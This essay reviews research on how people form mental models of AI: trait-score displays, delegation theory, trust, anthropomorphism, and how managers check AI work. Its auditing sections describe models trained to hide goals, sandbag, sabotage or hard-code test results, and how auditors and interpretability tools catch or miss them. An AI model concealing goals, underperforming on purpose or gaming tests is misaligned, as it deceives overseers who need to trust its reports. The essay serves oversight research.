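Each participant wrote a system prompt for a chatbot that would offer emotional support, then predicted where it would fall between pairs of opposites such as "sycophantic" and "honest". Then 42 of them saw their prompt's scores in a circular chart and the other 38 didn't. Everyone could chat with their chatbot for ten minutes and revise the prompt.

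The eight traits have two ends each, which makes 16 labels, but no prompt scored as toxic, so 15 were left to analyse. Participants misjudged 11 of them. They expected more honesty, empathy and encouragement, and less sycophancy, than the scores indicated.

The figure of 11 counts some mistakes twice. "Honest" and "sycophantic" are two ends of the same vector, so a person who places a chatbot too near the honest end will tend to be wrong about both. Participants' predictions correlated positively with the scores on all fifteen labels, including a correlation of 0.68 for empathy. As a group, they had a fair idea of which prompts would score higher, but their predictions were poorly calibrated.

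Some of the poor calibration may come from the scales. A displayed empathy score of 1 corresponded to the most extreme prompts the researchers had generated, but a participant who chose 9 out of 10 presumably was not using so exact a standard. Karny and colleagues acknowledge that converting coarse ratings may have made people's predictions look too extreme.

It isn't clear that thinking of the chatbot as human caused these errors. People had asked for a warm, honest companion and expected to get one. Someone who thought of the chatbot as a machine that follows instructions would have made the same prediction.

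### What the display changed

After the chat, people who had seen the display reported more trust in their chatbot than the others did, averaging 5.60 versus 5.13 on a seven-point scale. They rated the display's helpfulness 5.98 out of 7. However, the evidence that the display raised trust is weak, because the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ reliably between the groups, and the gap in final trust was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to reach statistical significance (p = 0.042).

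The display had no detectable effect on what people did. People in both groups tried about 1.6 prompts on average, and their chatbots ended up with similar scores. The groups were also about equally confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the study, Pataranutaporn concluded that "transparency alone is not enough".

At least one participant seems to have got a useful warning from the display. This person had explicitly asked for truth and honesty, saw from the chart that the chatbot didn't prioritise them, and then caught it presenting false information.

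It is unknown whether the display made people's predictions more accurate, because participants predicted the traits only before seeing it. The model was also very small, and ten minutes is a short time to learn how a companion behaves. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents another interpretability interface, but its user study collected only subjective ratings, so it also can't show whether the interface improved predictions.

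### A follow-up that measured accuracy

The same team measured accuracy the following year in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). In this study, 246 people rated a chatbot on six traits before and after a ten-minute conversation. Everyone did this first without a display. In a second session, some people again had no display, some saw a chart calculated from the system prompt alone, and some saw a chart that changed after every message.

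Chatting with the chatbot did not by itself improve people's predictions. In the first session, the typical error on a scale from −1 to 1 rose after the conversation, from 0.57 to 0.63 for a helpful assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for a role-playing character. In the second session, people with either chart made errors about a third of a standard deviation smaller than people without one. The changing chart helped more than the fixed one. People who never saw a chart became more confident in their ability to predict the chatbot, although their ratings were no better.

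But the charts showed the same scores that the researchers used to grade participants' ratings. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge a whole conversation, so they couldn't simply copy a reading. This is a fair point about exact figures, but a participant who remembers that the empathy marker was on the left for most of the conversation already knows much of the correct answer.

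One participant, P224, asked a chatbot for advice about making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator, ignored the chart, and judged the replies by reading them. P224 called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The study counts this rating as the largest possible miss because the chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn. But Karny and colleagues describe the replies as supportive on the surface, so P224's judgment would have helped an overseer predict what the chatbot would write next.

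The researchers argue that the score is preferable because text can conceal what a model is doing. A model might flatter the user at the expense of accuracy without this being obvious from its answer. That can happen, but the score then needs to be confirmed by later behaviour that people didn't expect from the text. Without that confirmation, the study shows that people can learn to read the chart, but not whether the chart helps them predict the chatbot's behaviour.

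### Clear models and unnoticed errors

An older series of experiments avoided this problem by using a model whose workings were fully known. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple formula. Some people saw the formula, including the amount it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the formula.

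The two-feature formula had the highest simulatability, meaning that people who saw it were the best at predicting its output. They were no more likely than others to follow its predictions, although doing so would usually have improved their own estimates.

The last apartment tested whether people would notice a mistake. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In a later experiment, they added a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared.

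A display can therefore help people predict what a model will do while making them worse at noticing when it is wrong. For example, an engineer watching six trait scores might not notice that the agent has opened the wrong folder. The remedy in the apartment study was simple, however, and an interface for overseeing agents could flag unusual actions in the same way.

### Investigators who look for a planted goal

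Tests on members of the public who have only ten minutes may be a poor way to judge interpretability. Specialists test their tools in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden tendency and another group tries to find it.

The best-known auditing game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and others. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), by Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, describes how four human teams investigated a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had learned about some fifty such biases, including a supposed preference for answers that recommend films, and had also learned to conceal what it was doing. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

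That result doesn't show how much the interpretability tools contributed. One method that used only the model's text revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples. The sparse autoencoder in the interpretability audit was also trained on the same documents that taught the model about the biases, an advantage that an overseer of a commercial agent wouldn't have.

Other human teams have had mixed results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models underperformed on purpose and others were harmless, so that false alarms would count against the auditors. The auditors classified one of five models correctly in the first phase and two of five in the second, while random guessing would average 2.5. In the second phase, they caught one sandbagging model, missed another and wrongly flagged two harmless ones.

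An auditor did much better when the saboteurs made no effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one researcher at Anthropic had two hours to identify three saboteurs among five models, using transcripts and reports from an automated agent. The researcher classified all five correctly. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur, because these summaries obscured clear evidence in individual transcripts.

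### Comparing investigators with and without the tools

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, which makes it hard to compare tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 models, including a secret preference for Russia's interests and a habit of praising only researchers from Anthropic. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

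Ordinary chat alone revealed the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the target model, without looking inside the target. The effect of tools that read or change activations depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the target learned its behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average change in success with activation tools |
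|---|---|---|
| From documents describing the behaviour | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | +6.7 percentage points |
| From example conversations | Imitating answers that reveal nothing | Less than 1 point |
| From documents describing the behaviour | Also learning from its own confessions as bad examples | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Also learning from its own confessions as bad examples | −3.8 points |

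The tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and by chatting with it, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features about regulation and criticism of government, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16. In another case, the investigator missed the significance of the evidence. A model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

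*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested interpretability techniques on 61 models with planted behaviours. Changing the training method or the way the training data was generated substantially changed how well the techniques worked, even when the planted behaviour was equally strong. Their performance was limited overall. A developer can't tell in advance which of these test models an agent with a real hidden goal would resemble.

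### Finding a goal and predicting behaviour

Finding a model's hidden goal helps an investigator predict its behavior, but the two tasks differ. In their replication of the 2025 game, Sheshadri and colleagues trained the model to exploit all but five of the biases, and it exploited those five as well. Anyone who had discovered the goal and knew the list of biases could have predicted this without attributing any human motive to the model, but they still couldn't have predicted whether a particular answer would end with a film recommendation.

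Most of an overseer's predictions are of the second kind, and so far interpretability tools have not helped with them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma 3 was shown a short piece of code that produced random numbers, and it gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min", which didn't work as those names suggest. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error once in 30 attempts.

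Claude Opus 4.8 read conversations and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the target model's behaviour. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for a second target model and for predictors from OpenAI and Google, and an overnight search for better ways to use the tools didn't change it.

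Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the same kinds of tool do better in auditing games because a planted tendency often shows up in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of Gemma's mistake, however, was visible in the prompt. The predictor needed to know that the names caused the error, but the tools' output rarely showed this kind of causal connection. For one tool, a judge found an explicit statement of cause in only 0.6% of the cases where an edit changed the behaviour.

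Practice on such cases worked better. After the researchers trained models on the results of many of these experiments, the models became much better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including on kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. A different model trained on the same results did just as well, so the improvement probably didn't come from special access to their own workings. This fits the experiment with Vicki, in which people improved after seeing the outcomes of many similar cases.

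The predictors were AI models, and nobody has shown that people would perform similarly. The researchers also kept only edits that had a clear effect or almost none, and they didn't let predictors alter the activations, since that would come close to running the experiment. Interpretability matters most when developers can't simply rerun the model with an edited prompt, for example when they want to know whether it behaved well only because it suspected a test.

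### What a label adds to a number

The software behind the MIT display computes a projection onto the difference between two averages, but the user sees a label such as "empathetic" or "sycophantic". Drew McDermott's test of replacing suggestive names with neutral ones is useful here too. Users would be unlikely to infer a character from a chart labeled "direction 4" with a value of 0.6.

The method does not fully support some of the labels. The follow-up study called the opposite of sycophancy "honest" and had no separate trait for truthfulness, so a chatbot that contradicted its user with invented facts could have scored as honest. The empathy vector may partly measure how emotional the subject is. The empathy score of one participant's chatbot dropped from slightly positive to −0.65 when the conversation turned to retirement accounts, and another's averaged −0.46 over questions about politics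 and savings.

Labels on the features of a sparse autoencoder can mislead in the same way. In the replication of the auditing game, one feature was active whenever the model exploited a bias. Before the training that gave the model its hidden goal, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. An overseer relying on a label from the original model would have read "chemistry" while the model was pursuing its hidden goal. Sheshadri and colleagues are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team.

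Defenders of these labels can reply that researchers can test them by intervening on the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to training methods, explains that pushing activations away from a trait's vector suppresses the trait. If a model agrees with users' mistakes more often when researchers strengthen the "sycophancy" direction, and less often when they weaken it, the label has some justification. Researchers studying emergent misalignment ran a similar test successfully, increasing and decreasing misbehaviour by adjusting single features.

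The label on a vector can also be misleading. Sheshadri and colleagues built an "honesty" vector for AuditBench from pairs of honest and dishonest responses. When they added it to the activations, models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have. Someone who took the label literally would have believed these confessions. The investigator wasted time on false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

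Even a successful intervention justifies a label such as "flattery" only for the behaviour that the researchers measured. A person who flatters the boss probably hides bad news as well. If the persona selection model is right, a language model may have learned these habits together from human writing, and the label would then also predict behaviour that the experiment didn't test. Researchers could test this by strengthening the direction that makes a coding agent agree with its user and checking whether the agent also stops reporting failed tests.

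## How mental models change trust, delegation and checking

A wrong prediction about an AI does harm only when someone acts on it. Suppose an engineer wrongly expects a coding agent to report every failed test. Running the tests anyway would reveal any failures the agent left out, but if the engineer relies on the agent's report and releases the code, customers get the bugs. The damage depends on how much people delegate to an AI and how carefully they check its work.

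### How a better-aligned AI can leave its user worse off

He and colleagues, whose experiment measured how badly people predict GPT-4o's choices, also worked out in theory what such mistakes do to delegation. In their model, a person has to act without knowing the details of a problem. For example, someone asked for a donation may know how effective charities are in general but not how effective this one is. The donor has three options:

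- Let the AI decide, which costs no effort.
- Pay a cost c, in time and attention, to study the charity and then decide.
- Give a default amount that would suit a typical charity.

The loss from a decision is the square of its distance from the ideal one, so a decision that is off by 2 is four times as bad as one that is off by 1. The default's average loss equals the variance of the ideal amount across charities, which we set to 1. In the simplest version, studying the charity reveals the ideal amount exactly, so the only loss is c.

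The AI understands the problem, but its choice differs from the ideal amount by a bias b, so the actual loss from delegating is b². The donor believes the bias is only r times its true size and therefore expects a loss of r²b². As in the experiment, a lower r means more anthropomorphic projection. The donor delegates when the expected loss is smaller than both c and 1.

Suppose r is 0.5 and b is 2.1. The donor expects a bias of 1.05 and a loss of 1.10 from delegating. The default gives a loss of 1, so the donor never delegates and loses the smaller of c and 1. Developers then improve the AI until b is 1.9. The donor now expects a bias of 0.95 and a loss of 0.90, and delegates whenever c is above 0.90. The true loss from delegating is 3.61, whereas the donor would have lost at most 1 without the improvement.

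The table extends the example to better AIs. Its averages are calculated by assuming that c is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2.

| True bias b | Loss the donor expects from delegating | True loss from delegating | When the donor delegates | Donor's average loss | Average loss with correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.10 | 4.41 | Never | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.9 | 0.90 | 3.61 | When c is above 0.90 | 2.18 | 0.75 |
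| 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | When c is above 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | When c is above 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The donor does worst just after the AI becomes good enough to seem worth using. Further improvement helps, and by the last row the donor's mistaken belief does almost no harm. The improvement from 2.1 to 1.9 did harm only because the donor responded by delegating more. As He and colleagues point out, a better-aligned AI could not hurt anyone who kept to a fixed rule about when to delegate.

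A lower r makes the problem worse. In the experiment with GPT-4o, the highest estimate of r was about 0.2. Someone with that r would sometimes delegate to an AI with any bias below 5, and could lose up to 25 times as much as with the default. But estimates from small economic choices don't reliably predict how an engineer would misjudge a coding agent.

Self-projection leads to a similar result. Suppose the AI does what suits the average person, and one user's ideal action differs from that by 1.9. If the user believes the AI shares half of this difference, they again expect a loss of 0.90, but the true loss is 3.61. A user whose ideal differs by 2.1 expects a loss of 1.10 and keeps the decision. The user with the more unusual taste ends up better off because they can easily see that the AI doesn't share it.

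All of this is theoretical, because the participants in the experiment predicted an AI's choices but never decided whether to delegate to it. The model also assumes that people never overestimate an AI's bias, but an overseer who expects an agent to scheme may overestimate it and delegate too little.

Unlike most overseers, the donor in the model also can't check the AI's answer after delegating. If the AI always gave 1.9 too much, a donor who saw its answer and subtracted the 0.95 excess they expected would cut the true loss from 3.61 to 0.90. So even an overseer with a poor mental model can avoid much of the damage by checking.

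According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that motivating people to oversee an AI may become harder and more expensive for organisations as the AI becomes more reliable. This can happen even when people judge the AI accurately. For example, an engineer who correctly believes that an agent fails in one session out of a thousand has little reason to read any given session closely.

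### Perceived intelligence and perceived feelings

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) found that whether people trust an AI more when they think it has a mind depends on which mental states they attribute to it.

In a study by Colombatto and colleagues in July and August 2024, 410 American adults answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice came from people who had taken the test earlier. When it disagreed with their answer, participants switched 58% of the time on average, which was the study's measure of advice-taking.

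Participants also rated ChatGPT on 20 mental capacities, either before or after the questions. Ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for intelligence, which included reasoning and memory, and 12 for experience, which included happiness and fear. People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. Those who attributed more experience to it took its advice somewhat less often, perhaps because they expected an emotional system to be less reliable on factual questions.

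People who were more inclined to think ChatGPT might be conscious did not take more of its advice. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), and the data were roughly 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. Yet these people were more likely to say that they trusted ChatGPT in general (a correlation of 0.25), so researchers who relied only on a questionnaire would have reached the opposite conclusion.

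This is some reassurance that overseers won't defer to an AI because they think it has feelings. The effect of thinking it has goals is less clear. The intelligence ratings included "planning" and "deciding", which suggests that attributing goals to an AI would increase trust. But in the ratings Chen and colleagues collected, "having intentions" clustered with feelings.

The study also can't show that anyone trusted ChatGPT too much. Participants were right 62.7% of the time before seeing the advice, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. Since there were only two possible answers, each was right in about half of the cases where they disagreed, so always switching to the advice would have worked about as well as never switching. The findings are also correlational, so the belief that ChatGPT is intelligent may not have caused people to follow its advice.

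Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, also found that people can trust a model without seeing it as more human. Across more than 2,000 interactions, a model's perceived competence predicted trust but not anthropomorphism. Perceived warmth predicted both, which fits less well with the finding about experience. But people may see a model as warm without thinking it has feelings, and may report trusting it without following its advice.

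Earlier work changed how the system was presented instead of measuring beliefs about its mind. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, showed 2,165 American adults the same written answers with or without a computer-generated voice. The voice made the system seem more human-like, by less than one point on a scale that went up to 25, and made people rate its answers as more accurate. Introducing answers with "I found" instead of "the system found" had no overall effect, though it made information about medication seem more accurate and less risky. Neither change had an overall effect on whether people said they would check the answers elsewhere. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, report that the voice had a similar effect on all four generations they compared.

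The participants in these studies were ordinary users or members of the public, and nobody had made them responsible for catching an AI's mistakes.

### Users who knew how a writing assistant worked

Rismani and colleagues came closer to measuring oversight by planting errors in an AI writing assistant's suggestions and counting how many of the errors people accepted. They showed 24 people a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, meant to give them a functional mental model of it. Another 24 watched a nine-minute video meant to give them a structural model, which also covered how a language model generates suggestions and how the software filters them.

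A short quiz showed that people had learned from the second video. For example, 79% of those who watched it knew that the assistant filtered its suggestions, compared with 21% of the others.

Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. They could press a key to see up to five suggested continuations, and the software put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. The researchers expected people who understood the assistant to control it better and accept fewer of these mistakes.

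The groups didn't differ reliably in how often they asked the assistant for suggestions, accepted them or edited them, and independent ratings of their letters' relevance, flow and tone were similar. But letters from people with the structural model contained more language errors for their length, a moderately large difference (d = 0.67).

| | Functional model | Structural model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, as a share of requests | 65% | 69% |
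| Accepted suggestions that contained a planted error | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Accepted suggestions with errors, per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Rating for ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

Both groups were checking to some extent. They picked suggestions with planted errors less often than the roughly 40% expected from choosing at random. In interviews, most people said they had noticed mistakes, and some said they avoided those suggestions or corrected them afterwards.

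Rismani and colleagues suggest that people relied on the assistant too much because the explanation made it seem more competent, but they present this as only one possible interpretation. People who understood the assistant may have paid more attention to content than to spelling. The longer video may also have left them more tired.

The result is also uncertain. In a pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by the structural group and 22% of those accepted by the functional group. In the main study, two-thirds of the functional group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the structural group. The difference in accepted errors per word was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for native language (p = 0.073). They did not report the same adjustment for errors in the finished letters.

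Neither video encouraged people to think of the assistant as human, so the study can't show whether human-like mental models lead to missed errors. It casts doubt, though, on the idea that overseers only need to learn how the system works. In the apartment-price experiment, people who could see the formula were likewise worse at correcting its worst prediction. Understanding adaptive cruise control helps drivers override it, perhaps because they can predict when it will fail. But knowing that a language model writes the suggestions doesn't help people tell which one contains a spelling mistake.

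Information about a particular answer may help more. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give a reader something specific to check.

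### Calling an AI an employee

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary working paper, reports the closest test of whether describing an AI as human-like causes people to miss errors. It analysed results from 813 human resources and finance managers who review other people's work. They had 20 minutes to check up to five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. Some read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. Others read that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee they supervised, or from Alex, a human employee.

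The researchers scored each manager's checking with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of errors the manager found, and precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. For example, a manager who finds 4 of 10 errors and wrongly flags 2 other passages has a recall of 0.40, a precision of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.50.

Across all the managers, describing the AI as an employee rather than a tool made no detectable difference to F1. It lowered F1 only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisational charts. In an initial survey, 23% of managers reported that their organisations did this. In this subgroup, F1 was 0.44 when the work was attributed to an AI tool and about 0.07 (16%) lower when the same work was attributed to an AI employee. These managers also assigned about 9 percentage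 points less of the responsibility for the documents to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says the study showed that managers found 18% fewer errors, but doesn't mention that this applied only to a subgroup. The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026) more accurately reports that the label generally made little difference.

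The subgroup result is suggestive but not strong, because there were only about 60 such managers in each condition if their share was the same in the experiment as in the survey. Their organisations also tended to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, although Wiles and colleagues did not find the same pattern for company size, industry or managers' own use of AI. In addition, managers read that they had only recently started using the AI tool, whereas ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. It would be reasonable to check a new tool more carefully.

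However, the human employee, Alex, had also been on the team for six months, and managers in the subgroup did not check Alex's work any less well than the AI tool's. This counts against the six months as the explanation, and against a simple version of the view that the human template misleads. If managers had checked ALEX-3's work less carefully because they thought of it as a person, they should have been just as careless with an actual person's work.

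Greater trust doesn't explain the result well either. Managers could ask for another person to review the documents, which earned them money if they had found fewer than half the errors but lost them money if they had found most of them. In the subgroup, half asked for another review of the AI tool's work, compared with about 72% for the AI employee's. Managers who trusted ALEX-3 more should have asked less often. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Emma Wiles said managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road".

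The managers may therefore have predicted ALEX-3's mistakes well but thought that finding them was someone else's job. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* recounts an interview with a manager whose organisation has an agent called Kevin. The manager said that people usually respond to errors with "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" and don't ask about whoever approved Kevin's work.

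Wiles and colleagues did not ask managers what goals they thought ALEX-3 had or what mistakes they expected from it. None of these experiments directly links attributing human goals to an AI with missing its errors. The managers resemble professional overseers more than the cover-letter writers do, since reviewing documents is part of their job, but they were checking finished drafts, not supervising an agent that could act while they read.

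Uncertainty about responsibility can also make people delegate less. In interviews for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers said that treating a model as a teammate made it unclear who was responsible for its errors. Some delayed using capable systems, restricted them or avoided them. The interviewees found it productive to think of a model as a teammate when brainstorming, where a person would still decide what to keep.

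Wiles and colleagues recommend making a named person responsible for each AI agent's work and setting standards for how that person reviews it. They haven't tested this, but it would address both the managers' habit of passing the checking on to others and the developers' reluctance to use a capable system. An engineer could still call the agent a teammate, as long as everyone knew the engineer was responsible for the code.
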